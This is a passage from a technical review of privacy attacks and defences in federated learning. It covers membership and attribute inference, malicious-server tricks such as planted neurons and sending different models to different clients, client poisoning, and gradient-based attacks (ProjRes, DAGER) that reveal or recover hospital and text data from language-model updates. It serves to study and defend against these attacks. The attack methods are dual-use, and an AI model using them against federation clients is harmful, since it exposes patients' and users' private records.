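*Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a sum of clients' updates hides one client's update. In its game, an honest-but-curious server knows two possible updates, $x$ and $x'$, and knows that the target client submitted one of them. The server sees the sum from a single round and guesses which of the two updates the sum contains.

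The sum is the target's update plus $y$, the total of the other clients' updates, which acts as noise. If there are many clients and their updates are independent, $y$ is approximately Gaussian. The server estimates its mean and covariance matrix $\Sigma_y$ by simulating clients, then uses a likelihood-ratio test, as LiRA does. Its success depends on the distance between the two candidates relative to the noise:

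$$\Delta = \sqrt{(x-x')^{\top}\,\Sigma_y^{-1}\,(x-x')}, \qquad \text{TPR} = 1 - \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR}) - \Delta\big)$$

Adding clients increases the noise in each entry of the update, but the server can combine evidence from all the entries. Ngo and colleagues show that if the updates are limited only in length, $\Delta$ for the most distinguishable pair is at least $2\sqrt{d/m}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in an update and $m$ is the number of other clients. Models usually have far more weights than a round has clients, so the noise gives little protection.

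The experiments used 100 clients, of which 60, 70 or 90 took part in the first round of FedAvg. On ADULT, a set of census records, the model had only 210 weights, and the server reached a TPR of about 99.5% at an FPR of about 0.5%. Having 90 clients take part instead of 60 made little difference. The server made even fewer errors on handwritten digits, where the model had 7,850 weights.

These results are about whole updates, not patients' records. The server had to choose between two updates, which the researchers had selected as the easiest pair to tell apart among 5,000 simulated ones for ADULT. An attacker testing for one record must distinguish two almost identical updates. Each ADULT client had about 300 records, and replacing one changes an update roughly $\sqrt{300}$, or 17, times less than replacing them all. As a rough illustration, an error rate of 0.5% corresponds to a $\Delta$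 of 5.2, and dividing this by 17 gives 0.3. The attack would then be about 56% accurate, with a TPR of about 0.3% at an FPR of 0.1%. Even this estimate assumes that the server knows all the client's other records.

Other assumptions favour the client. Ngo and colleagues allow the server only one round and assume that the updates are independent, which makes them harder to separate. However, the attack would be difficult to run on a large network, because the covariance matrix for 1.7 million weights has about 3 trillion entries. The study shows that summing updates is not enough by itself to hide one of them, but it doesn't measure the risk to a typical patient.

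Ngo and colleagues conclude that clients need to add noise. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021) describes a method in which each client adds a small amount of random noise before masking, and the total noise in the sum is enough for a formal privacy guarantee.

### Raising the loss on a candidate

In the gradient-ascent attack of Nasr and colleagues, the attacker raises the loss on the candidate record $z$ by reversing the usual training step:

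$$w' = w + \gamma\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the step raises the loss on Anna's record from 0.5 to 2.0. After her hospital next trains the model locally, the loss might fall to 0.8 if she is a member but only to 1.7 if she is not.

The attack works only if the hospital that holds Anna's record trains soon after the change and its other patients don't resemble her so closely that training on them would lower the loss anyway. A server can change the global model directly, while a fellow client can only submit a changed update, which averaging dilutes. Both can see the result in the global model, so secure aggregation doesn't prevent the attack, though it does hide which hospital lowered the loss.

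*The Federation Strikes Back* attributes a second active strategy to Nasr and colleagues, in which a malicious server isolates its target. The server stops mixing other clients' updates into the model it sends to the target, so the model keeps fitting the target's own records and averaging no longer weakens that fit.

### A neuron that responds to one record

*Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attack that needs only one round. The server plants a neuron that is active for the candidate record and inactive for all others. The network uses ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is zero or negative. An inactive neuron has a gradient of zero, so a non-zero gradient for the planted neuron indicates that the client trained on the candidate.

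A neuron in the first layer can't do this reliably. If we ignore the constant term, the neuron is active for the candidate record $t$ when $w \cdot t > 0$. Suppose two other records differ from $t$ in only one feature, one slightly higher and the other lower by the same amount. Their values of $w \cdot x$ average to $w \cdot t$, so at least one is positive, and the neuron is active for that record too. The server therefore uses a neuron in the second layer, which can have a curved boundary around the candidate. It trains this neuron on its own data, labelling the candidate 1 and all other records 0.

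In tests with batches of 20 to 100 images, the server was right in nearly 100% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. The server knew the data distribution and received the target client's gradient separately from other clients' gradients.

Nguyen and colleagues then protected the clients with local differential privacy, in which each client randomises its data before training. The server responded by training the neuron on many randomised copies of the candidate. Against one protection method, BitRand, the attack's accuracy was still at least 77% at a privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ of 5 or more. At a stricter $\varepsilon$ of 3 to 4, its accuracy was at least 67% on celebrity faces, 62% on CIFAR-10 and 58% on ImageNet photographs. Values below 3 severely damaged the model.

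The paper also offers a "certified guarantee of success" for any $\varepsilon$ above 1, which applies to the neuron's average value over many randomised copies. That average can be positive even if many of the copies fail to activate the neuron, so an attack with this guarantee can be right only 58% of the time.

Accuracy also doesn't show how selective the neuron must be. A client with 100 unrelated records causes a false alarm if any of those records activates the neuron. For an FPR of 0.1%, an unrelated record must therefore activate it only about once in 100,000 cases. If the server receives only the sum of the updates from 100 such clients, the rate must be about once in 10 million. Secure aggregation makes the attack harder and hides which client has the record, but a sufficiently selective neuron would still reveal that someone in the federation has it.

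Later work extends the attack to other networks. *Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Federated Large Language Models* (2024) adapts it to language models, including a version for self-attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other. *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* (2025) derives minimum success rates for attacks on image models when clients use local differential privacy.

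### Different models for different clients

Pasquini and colleagues showed that a malicious server can recover one client's update from a secure sum without breaking the cryptography. In the example with three hospitals, the server sends the correct model to A and a sabotaged model to B and C. The sabotaged weights keep the ReLU neurons inactive for every input, so B and C compute gradients of zero. The updates are then 12, 0 and 0. The masks cancel as usual, and the sum is 12, which is A's update.

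With FedAvg, B and C return the sabotaged weights unchanged, so the server can subtract them from the sum. The attack works for any number of clients and requires only that the server can send different models to different clients in the same round. The server doesn't need colluding clients or knowledge of the clients' data. Once it has A's update, it can use any of the passive attacks that secure aggregation was supposed to stop.

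A stealthier version suppresses only a few entries of the gradient, perhaps two out of millions. The other clients return zero for those entries and normal values for the rest. The server alters A's model so that the same entries are non-zero only if A's batch has a chosen property, such as containing a particular record. This combines isolation with the idea behind the planted neuron, and it reveals which client has the record.

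### Poisoning by a client

A malicious client has less control than a server, but it can still influence the global model. In Mo and colleagues' FedPoisonMIA attack, the client mislabels its candidate records and computes a gradient on them. If an honest client trains on one of these records with the correct label, the global model tends to keep classifying it correctly, so the attacker takes a correct prediction as a sign of membership.

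A gradient from mislabelled records alone would stand out, so the attacker mixes it with a gradient from correctly labelled ones:

$$g_{\text{malicious}} = \alpha\, g_{\text{attack}} + g_{\text{mask}}$$

The attacker chooses the masking records and the factor $\alpha$ so that the resulting gradient differs in direction from the honest gradients as much as possible, but by no more than the two most different honest gradients differ from each other. A server that discards outliers may then remove an honest client's gradient instead of the attacker's.

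Mo and colleagues also propose a defence called Angular Trimmed-mean (ATM). The server measures the angle between every pair of updates, discards those with the largest average angles, and averages the rest. The table shows accuracy in the best round for ten clients, one of them malicious, with evenly divided data. The first three columns are for ordinary FedAvg.

| Data | Passive attack | Gradient ascent | FedPoisonMIA | FedPoisonMIA against ATM |
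|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital discharges | 64.3% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.0% | 72.7% | 91.3% | 71.3% |
| STL10 photographs | 61.7% | 80.7% | 90.0% | 82.7% |
| FER2013 faces | 63.0% | 82.3% | 93.3% | 78.6% |

The passive attack and gradient ascent use the same test for membership, so the difference between the first two columns shows how much the tampering helps. On the hospital records, tampering adds 18 percentage points.

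The attacker in this table could see every honest client's gradient, which a client in an ordinary federation cannot. Without those gradients, FedPoisonMIA was still 84.3% accurate on the hospital records. But that test had ten malicious clients out of 50, twice the proportion in the main test, which may have made up for the missing gradients. With one malicious client, accuracy fell as the number of honest clients grew.

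ATM reduced the attack's accuracy but left it well above that of the passive attack. Mo and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack designed to evade ATM by adjusting its gradient. Against ATM, it was less accurate than the original attack on all four datasets, reaching 74.3% on the hospital records. An attacker could keep using the original, so this test is weak evidence of how well ATM would work against a better-designed adaptive attack. The paper's theorem bounds errors in the angles, not membership leakage.

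### Detecting tampering

| Attack | What a client could notice | Check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | A sudden rise in the loss on one of its records | Clients verify the sum and compute the new model themselves | Tampering by a client, whose update is a valid part of the sum |
| Planted neuron | A neuron that is inactive for almost all its records | The same | A neuron planted in the initial model |
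| Different models | Zero gradients, but only at the other clients; the target may receive a normal model | Clients compare fingerprints of the models they received | One malicious model sent to everyone |
| Poisoning by a client | Sudden errors on some of its records | The server discards unusual updates, as in ATM | Updates that resemble honest ones |

The signs in the second column can also appear without an attack, because losses fluctuate during normal training and neurons can become permanently inactive by accident. Nguyen and colleagues compared the distribution of their malicious weights with that of normal weights and found them nearly indistinguishable. They conclude that clients couldn't detect the attack from this distribution. Other tests might still detect it, such as checking whether the new weights follow from the previous round.

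Pasquini and colleagues note that verifying the sum of client updates is pointless if the server alone updates the model, because the server can compute the sum correctly and then send out a model that doesn't reflect it. Clients have to apply the verified sum themselves, which is a change to the usual protocol.

It is simpler for clients to compare the models they receive. Each client can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights, and exchange it with the others through signed messages. Clients A and B can also derive their shared mask from both their secret and the model's hash, so that the masks cancel only if both received the same model. A server that sends different models then gets a meaningless sum.

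Defences against malicious clients are hard to combine with secure aggregation. Bai and colleagues list secure aggregation and anomaly detection as separate kinds of defence. ATM, which is a form of anomaly detection, needs to see every client's update, and secure aggregation hides those updates. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* notes that most defences against poisoning have this problem, and the two exceptions it cites restrict clients to sending only the sign of each entry. A federation must therefore trust its server with individual updates if it wants to use ATM or most other ways of screening its clients.

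### Whether an active attacker is realistic

Nguyen and colleagues argue that assuming an honest-but-curious server understates the risk, because a real server can depart from the protocol. Pasquini and colleagues point out that the designers of the two most influential secure aggregation protocols also considered malicious servers. The designers proved the aggregation secure against such servers but did not claim the same for federated training as a whole. Clients have little opportunity to notice an attack that works in one round.

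The argument for concentrating on passive attackers is that they take fewer risks. A coordinator who sends altered models to hospitals leaves evidence in every copy, while one who only analyses stored updates can try new attacks years later. Without secure aggregation, a server also has little reason to tamper, because it can already inspect each client's update (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, 2026).

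The company that runs the server for a phone app often writes the app too. If it were malicious, it could change the app to upload the data directly. Active attacks are therefore more relevant when outsiders can inspect the app, or when an intruder has taken over the server but not the app. Hospitals are more likely to control their own software, so a dishonest coordinator would have to attack them through the models it sends.

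## Membership inference when language models are fine-tuned together

Hospitals that want a language model to sort discharge letters would rarely train one from scratch. They would take a model pretrained on a huge collection of text and fine-tune it by continuing its training on their own letters. In a federation, all the hospitals start from the same pretrained model and share their updates as usual. Such a model can have billions of weights, so clients often freeze them all and train only small matrices that they add to the model.

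An adapter is a small module placed after one of the model's layers. At that point, the model represents each token of a text as a list $x$ of $d$ numbers. The adapter compresses them to $r$ numbers, expands these again, and adds the result to $x$:

$$\text{Adapter}(x) = x + W_{\text{up}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{down}}\,x)$$

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead adds the product of two small matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$:

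$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$W_{\text{down}}$ and $A$ compress from the model's hidden width $d$ to the bottleneck width $r$, called the rank in LoRA, and $W_{\text{up}}$ and $B$ expand back to $d$. If $d$ is 4,096 and $r$ is 16, $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072 entries, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W_0$. The server receives gradients or new values only for the small matrices.

Fine-tuned models leak membership far more than models pretrained on web-scale text. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, cite earlier findings that attacks on pretrained models often fail, and that apparent successes often came from differences in content between member and non-member texts. They attacked centrally fine-tuned models, using 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, with query access to both the fine-tuned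 model and its pretrained version. The attack uses only the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly, and measures whether fine-tuning still made the correct token more likely. After full fine-tuning on news articles, it found 82.6% of members for GPT-2 and 99.0% for Llama-2-7B, at a false positive rate of 1%. With rank-16 LoRA, it found only 1.5% for GPT-2 and 17.6% for Llama-2-7B. LoRA therefore seems to protect well against someone who queries the finished model, but an attack by a server that sees gradients doesn't depend on the model memorising anything.

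### Why earlier attacks weaken

*Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, examines why attacks designed for image classifiers do badly on federated language models. A pretrained model needs little further training. BERT-Base, a small language model, had nearly converged after one pass over a set of film-review sentences, while an image classifier needed more than twenty passes over CIFAR-10. An attack that follows a record's loss over many rounds therefore has little change to measure. Clients also usually freeze the embedding layer, so an attacker can't use its gradient to learn which words occurred in a batch.

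The gradient cosine works best when different records have gradients at right angles to each other. But in BERT-Base, the hidden representations of different sentences had cosines between 0.91 and 1, and their gradients remained highly correlated. Training a shadow model on the film reviews also took more than 50 times as much GPU memory as training one on CIFAR-10.

FedMIA, which compares the target's updates with those of other clients, had an AUC of 0.75 on BERT-Base when the clients trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. On Qwen2.5-14B, a much larger model, its AUC was 0.53. The attacks in *Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Federated Large Language Models* avoid some of these problems but require a server that tampers with the model.

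### How ProjRes works

ProjRes, short for projection residual, is a passive attack that needs one gradient from the target client. It works on any trained linear layer that receives representations of private text, such as $W_{\text{down}}$ in an adapter or $A$ in LoRA. If the client's batch contains $T$ tokens with representations $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the gradient of the layer is

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \delta_i\, x_i^{\top}$$

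Here $\delta_i$ is the error signal for token $i$, a list of $r$ numbers showing how the loss changes with each output of the layer. Every row of $G$ is a weighted sum of the representations in the batch. If there are few enough tokens and their error signals are linearly independent, the reverse also holds, and each representation is a weighted sum of the rows of $G$. The attack has four steps:

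1. The server runs the candidate text through the model as far as the trained layer and records its representation $x$.
2. It computes the space $S$ spanned by the rows of $G$, meaning all weighted sums of these rows.
3. It projects $x$ onto $S$, which gives the closest point in that space, $\Pi_S x$.
4. It adds up the absolute differences between the entries of $x$ and $\Pi_S x$. If this residual is below a threshold, such as 0.01, the server labels the text a member.

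Suppose representations have only three entries and the bottleneck width is 2. The batch contains two tokens, $x_1 = (1, 0, 1)$ and $x_2 = (0, 1, 1)$, with error signals $\delta_1 = (1, 2)$ and $\delta_2 = (1, -1)$. The server sees only the gradient:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In both rows, the third entry is the sum of the first two. $S$ is the plane of all vectors with this property. The member $(1, 0, 1)$ lies in the plane, so its residual is 0. For the non-member $(1, 1, 1)$, the closest point in the plane is $(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{4}{3})$. Each entry differs by one-third, so the residual is 1.

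The vector $(1, 1, 2)$ would also pass the test, although it was not in the batch. Such a coincidence is unlikely when $S$ has a few hundred dimensions in a space of several thousand. Texts that begin with the same words are a more practical problem. A model that reads from left to right gives those words identical representations in each text, so the server must test a later token.

The test fails if the bottleneck is too narrow. With a width of 1, the server in the example would receive only the first row of $G$, and the member and the non-member would both have a residual of 1. It also fails if the batch contains too many tokens. With a third token such as $(1, 0, 0)$ and a wide enough bottleneck, the rows would span all three dimensions, and every candidate would have a residual of 0. An exact test therefore requires

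$$T \leq r \quad \text{and} \quad T < d$$

where $T$ counts the tokens of all texts in the batch, so longer texts and larger batches both use up the available dimensions. An adapter with half the hidden width of BERT-Base has $r = 384$, which is enough for 16 sentences of 24 tokens. Neurons that are inactive for the whole batch reduce this number further.

### What the tests found

In the main tests, 30 clients trained with FedSGD on randomly divided data, and the server attacked in round 50. A text counted as a member only if it was in the client's current batch of 16, rather than anywhere in its dataset. Each adapter had half the model's hidden width. The table gives the AUC, with the average number of words in a batch under each dataset's name.

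| Model | Bottleneck width | CoLA sentences (123 words) | SST-5 film-review sentences (306 words) | Yelp tips (183 words) | IMDB film reviews (3,741 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 384 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.894 | 0.807 |
| GPT2-Large | 640 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.880 | 0.819 |
| Llama3-8B | 2,048 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2,560 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.867 |

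The ProjRes paper claims accuracy near 100% in most scenarios, but only half of these combinations reach that level. IMDB batches have more words than any of the bottlenecks can hold, so some loss of accuracy is expected. On BERT-Base with IMDB, FedMIA reached 0.736, not far behind ProjRes. The paper attributes the Yelp results to padding, which extends every text in a batch to the length of the longest. But even 16 texts of 113 words, the length of the longest text in the dataset, would fit the bottleneck of Qwen2.5-14B, so padding can't fully explain the results.

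With a fixed threshold of 0.01, the attack on BERT-Base made no errors on CoLA. On Yelp, it found 84% of members and wrongly flagged none of the 100 non-members. A real attacker could use such a threshold without knowing any members. The attack on CoLA worked as well after one pass over the data as after 400, because it detects that a text contributed to the gradient, not that the model has memorised it. Defences against overfitting therefore don't address the cause of the leak.

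Further tests with Qwen2.5-14B on SST-5 varied the batch size and the trained module. The attack had an AUC of 1.000 for every module with batches of up to 64 sentences.

| Trained module | Width | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward down-projection | 5,120 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.963 |
| Query projection in the attention layer | 5,120 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.953 |
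| Wide adapter | 4,267 | 0.996 | 0.972 | 0.744 |
| Narrow adapter | 2,560 | 0.983 | 0.947 | 0.637 |
| LoRA | 2,560 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.958 |

Some of these results are better than the theory allows. A batch of 1,024 sentences has about 19,600 words, while the query projection takes inputs of 5,120 dimensions. If the rows of the gradient span all of those dimensions, every candidate fits and the AUC should be 0.5, but the reported value is 0.953. This may be because most tokens have error signals close to zero and hardly affect the gradient. The published results also probably contain a copying error, because the AUCs for batches of 384 and 640 are identical in each of the five modules, as are those for 512 and 786.

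The LoRA result is weak evidence about LoRA as people normally use it, because a rank of 2,560 is extremely high. Ilić and colleagues used a rank of 16, at which the gradient of $A$ spans at most 16 dimensions. An average SST-5 sentence has more words than that, so the exact test would fail even for a batch of one.

Limited hardware is another reason for caution. When comparing the attacks' memory use and running time, the researchers ran Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B with only their first two layers. If they did the same in the accuracy tests, the earlier attacks may have done poorly partly because the models could hardly perform the task.

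The test behind ProjRes can also recover text without a candidate text to check. *DAGER* (2024) describes an attack that checks every token in the model's vocabulary against the gradient of the first attention layer. It then builds sentences from the tokens that pass, checking each step against the second layer's gradient. With GPT-2 (hidden width 768), the attack recovered 64 CoLA sentences perfectly, but its score for matching words fell to 30% with 128 sentences. With Llama-2-7B (hidden width 4,096), the score for 128 sentences was still 99.5%.

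This recovery still worked when clients took several local training steps. After ten passes over 16 short film reviews in batches of four, the score was 95%. With LoRA of rank 256 on Llama-2, it was 94% to 95%. A server that can use ProjRes may therefore be able to read the texts directly, at least when a client trains on little text. A hospital that trains on thousands of letters before sending its update would exceed the token limit many times over.

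### Whether ProjRes defeats differential privacy

The ProjRes abstract states that the attack "remains effective even under strong differential privacy defenses". In the tests behind this claim, clients trained BERT-Base with adapters on CoLA. They clipped their gradients to a maximum length of 1.0 and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each entry. The paper gives no $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$ and does not specify whether the protection applies to a record, a batch or a client.

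These details determine the strength of the guarantee. Xu, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FedLoRA*, a method that adds noise to LoRA updates, use the standard formula for the noise required with a clipping bound $C$:

$$\sigma \geq \frac{C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

With $C = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 480 for a $\sigma$ of 0.01. But the formula is proven only for $\varepsilon$ below 1, and the true $\varepsilon$ is much larger when the noise is weak. The table uses the exact calculation for Gaussian noise, assuming that one protected unit can change the gradient by at most 1.

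| Noise $\sigma$ | Implied $\varepsilon$ for one round | AUC, batch of 4 | AUC, batch of 16 | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 5,400 | 0.996 | 0.863 | 84.1% |
| 0.1 | about 92 | 0.534 | 0.524 | 51.0% |
| 1 | about 4.4 | 0.501 | 0.507 | 50.9% |
| 1.5 | about 2.8 | 0.504 | 0.511 | 55.7% |

The attack worked well only at $\sigma = 0.01$, where the guarantee is so weak that it permits an almost perfect attack. If the clients clipped each sentence's gradient separately and averaged 16 of them before adding the noise, one sentence could change the result only one-sixteenth as much. The implied $\varepsilon$ for that sentence would then be about 45, which is still too weak to rule out an almost perfect attack. At $\sigma = 1$, where the guarantee limits attacks somewhat, the attack did no better than guessing. The results are therefore compatible with differential privacy and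 don't support the word "strong".

The attack did better early in training. After one pass over the data, with $\sigma = 0.1$, its AUC was 1.000 for a single sentence and 0.911 for two, but only 0.537 for 16. A differential privacy guarantee with $\varepsilon = 92$ does not rule out these results either.

The tests show that noise can reduce a model's accuracy. Without a defence, the model was 91.2% accurate, but at $\sigma = 0.1$ it was no better than random guessing between the two classes. Xu and colleagues chose an $\varepsilon$ of 25 for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B with LoRA. With FedAvg, the score fell from 44.6% to 42.5% on a test of general knowledge and from 38.1% to 22.7% on a test of counterfactual reasoning. They did not run a membership attack, so their results show only how the noise affected performance.

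Weak noise may also appear to protect clients only because the attack wasn't designed to handle it. DAGER's test of individual tokens almost completely fails on noisy gradients. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaced this yes-or-no test with a gradual search for representations that lie close to the spanned space. Its attack still scored above 70% on word matching at noise levels up to $\sigma = 0.001$. ProjRes, if redesigned in this way, might tolerate more noise, though only within the limits of the formal guarantee.

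Pruning, in which clients send only the largest entries of the gradient, reduced accuracy less. Removing 99% of the entries lowered the AUC to 0.537 for batches of 16, while the model remained 87.6% accurate, but the AUC for a single sentence was 0.730. The researchers did not test secure aggregation, which they consider too resource-intensive for fine-tuning. It would probably be effective, because the sum of 30 clients' gradients covers about 3,700 words of CoLA, far more than the 384 dimensions of the bottleneck. Secure aggregation also needs fewer resources for these small updates than it would for the full model.

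### Fixing the input projection in advance

Jiang and Shen (2026), in *FISGuard*, propose a defence that changes which matrix the clients train. The server first runs public texts through the pretrained model and finds the $r$ directions in which their representations vary most. These directions form a matrix $Q$, which replaces $W_{\text{down}}$ or $A$ and stays fixed. The clients train only the second matrix, $U$, so the change to the layer's weights is $UQ$. Their gradient is now

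$$G_U = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \delta_i\,(Qx_i)^{\top}$$

The server now receives weighted sums of the compressed representations instead of the full ones. If the rows of $G_U$ span all $r$ dimensions, every candidate has a residual of 0. In the three-dimensional example, if $Q$ keeps only the first two entries, the two members become $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. These span the whole plane, so the non-member, which becomes $(1, 1)$, also has a residual of 0.

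ProjRes gives an exact test only when $T \leq r$, and FISGuard protects fully only when the batch contains at least $r$ linearly independent token representations. A client that trains on one short sentence may have fewer, and the attack could then still work on the compressed representations. A smaller $r$ makes full protection easier but discards more of the information the model needs for its task.

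Jiang and Shen tested the defence on BERT-Base and GPT-2 Large with three datasets, using adapters and LoRA. ProjRes had an AUC close to 0.5 in most of the 12 combinations. Each test had 100 members and 100 non-members, so the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.5 runs from about 0.42 to 0.58, and some leakage could remain. They describe the defended model as nearly as accurate as the undefended one, but show accuracy only in charts, so the exact loss of accuracy is unclear.

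ProjRes was the only attack in these tests, and Jiang and Shen did not try an adaptive one. They acknowledge that their proof covers only the ProjRes score, not other membership attacks. The server still receives each client's exact gradient for $U$. It could apply the gradient cosine to this gradient, or follow a candidate text's loss over several rounds. The high similarity between texts weakens such attacks, but FISGuard does nothing specific to stop them.

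## Attribute inference from updates and finished models

Strictly speaking, attribute inference means recovering a hidden field of a training record, such as a patient's diagnosis. Many federated studies instead use the term for inferring a trait of a client from its updates, such as whether a phone's owner is a man or a woman. When an update is computed from more records, one patient's diagnosis is harder to recover because each record contributes less, but a trait that all the records share is easier to recognise because every record repeats it.

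### What counts as success

If 80% of patients don't smoke, an attacker who calls everyone a non-smoker is 80% accurate. Li and colleagues therefore measure accuracy $p$ relative to the accuracy $p^*$ of always guessing the most common value:

$$\frac{p - p^*}{1 - p^*}$$

The score is 0 for an attacker who does no better than that guess and 1 for one who is always right.

The attribute advantage, which Yeom and colleagues introduced, makes a different comparison. The attacker sees the known fields of a record that comes either from the training set or from the population at large, and guesses the hidden field. The advantage is the difference in accuracy between the two cases:

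$$\text{advantage} = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{member}] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{non-member}]$$

A third baseline is imputation, the standard statistical practice of predicting a missing field from the other fields, without access to the model. The choice of baseline can greatly change how successful an attack appears. Suppose an attacker is right for 85% of members and 83% of non-members, imputation is right for 80%, and 70% of people have the most common value. The attacker's accuracy on members is then 15 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common value, 5 points higher than imputation, and 2 points higher than the attacker's accuracy on non-members.

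| Compared with | What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most common value | Gain over a blind guess | 0.50 on the scale of Li and colleagues |
| Imputation | What access to the model adds | 5 percentage points |
| Non-members | What training on this person's record adds | 2 percentage points |

For a client's trait, the attacker often knows nothing else about the client, so guessing from base rates is the natural baseline.

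### Matching the gradient

*A Novel Attribute Reconstruction Attack in Federated Learning* (Lyu and Chen, 2021) studies a server that knows every field of a client's records except one. The server tries possible values for that field, computes the gradient the completed records would produce, and keeps the values whose gradient has the highest cosine similarity to the client's real update.

Suppose a hospital trains a logistic regression on two patients. Each record contains a constant 1, a known medication field and a hidden diagnosis field. Anna takes the medication and died within the year, while Beth doesn't take it and survived. With all weights at zero, the model gives both a 50% risk of death, so the error $p - y$ is −0.5 for Anna and 0.5 for Beth. If only Anna has the diagnosis, the hospital sends the average gradient $(0, -0.25, -0.25)$. The server compares it with four possibilities:

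| Anna's diagnosis | Beth's diagnosis | Simulated gradient | Cosine with the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $(0, -0.25, 0)$ | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | $(0, -0.25, -0.25)$ | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | $(0, -0.25, 0.25)$ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | $(0, -0.25, 0)$ | 0.71 |

Fifty patients would give $2^{50}$ combinations of hidden values, too many to try. Lyu and Chen therefore let the guess for each hidden field take intermediate values, such as 30% yes and 70% no, and improve all the guesses together in small steps, as in ordinary training.

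The attack weakens as the number of patients grows, because the server has to extract more hidden values from updates of the same size. If a third patient, Clara, also died, her error at zero weights is the same as Anna's. The server then receives the same gradient whether only Anna, only Clara or all three patients have the diagnosis. Updates from later rounds, computed at other weights, can help to separate these cases.

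Lyu and Chen tested the attack on shopping records, where each field shows whether a customer bought a certain product. The server isolated the client by sending back the client's own model instead of the average, and the client updated its model once per pass over all its records. The server also knew each customer's class and how common the hidden purchase was. For comparison, they trained an imputation model on 1,000 public records to predict the purchase from the customer's other purchases.

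| Client's records | Product 130: imputation | Product 130: matching | Product 595: imputation | Product 595: matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82.0% | 100% | 70.0% | 100% |
| 100 | 85.0% | 100% | 76.0% | 99.0% |
| 500 | 82.6% | 92.4% | 73.4% | 80.8% |
| 1,000 | 82.4% | 83.1% | 70.9% | 75.9% |

With 50 or 100 records, the update clearly revealed information that imputation could not. With 1,000 records, the gain for product 130 was within the margin of error. The comparison also favours matching. The imputation model didn't use the customer's class, and the matching results are for the best of five choices of training rounds, though a real attacker wouldn't know which was best.

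Ordinary training in small batches removed most of the gain. When a client with 100 records used batches of 8, matching was 85% accurate for product 130 and 69% for product 595, no better than imputation. Isolation mattered less, since matching was still 97% and 86% accurate with ten clients, no isolation and steps on all 100 records at once. Matching worked best early in training, when gradients are large, whereas the membership attack by Nasr and colleagues worked best late.

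### Choosing the value that best fits the model

An attacker can also test possible values on a model instead of an update. Given a model with weights $\theta$, the attacker tries each value $s$ of the hidden field with the known fields $v$ and outcome $y$, and chooses the one with the lowest loss:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_{s}\ \ell\big(\theta, (v, s, y)\big)$$

Suppose a linear model of medical bills adds $20,000 for smokers. It predicts $8,000 for a patient if she doesn't smoke and $28,000 if she does. If her bill was $26,000, smoking fits better. The attacker can go wrong only if the model's error on her true record is at least half the effect of smoking, or $10,000. Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, turn this into a minimum accuracy for a yes-or-no field in a linear model:

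$$\text{accuracy} \geq 1 - \frac{4E}{\theta_s^2}$$

$E$ is the model's mean squared error on the client's records and $\theta_s$ is the weight of the hidden field. With a typical error of $4,000, the attacker infers the field correctly for at least 84% of patients. For a field that changes the bill by only $5,000, the bound is negative, so it gives no guarantee. The bound applies even if the model wasn't trained on these patients, as long as it fits them well.

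A model that fits one client's data closely has a smaller $E$ than a global model that has to fit every client's data. In Diana and colleagues' attack, the attacker therefore first approximates the client's optimal local model, which is the model that training on that client's data alone would produce once the loss stopped falling. The attacker then chooses the values that fit best under that model.

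Gradient matching can be a weak way to infer attributes. In one test, four clients trained a network on US census records, and the attacker tried to infer each person's gender. When the target client held more than 256 records, matching was 71% accurate if the model predicted whether a person's income was above the median, but only 50% accurate, no better than chance, if the model predicted the income itself. Even with 64 records, matching was only 60% accurate when the model predicted the income itself.

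For a linear model, a passive attacker can calculate the optimal local model from a few exchanges. Suppose the model has a single weight, and the client's training always moves it 20% of the way to its local optimum. The server sends 0 and receives 2, then sends 5 and receives 6. The change was 2 at a weight of 0 and 1 at a weight of 5, so it would be zero at 10, which must be the local optimum. With $d$ weights, the same reasoning requires $d + 1$ exchanges. The result is exact if the client uses all its data in every step. With smaller batches, it is an estimate that improves as the attacker observes more exchanges.

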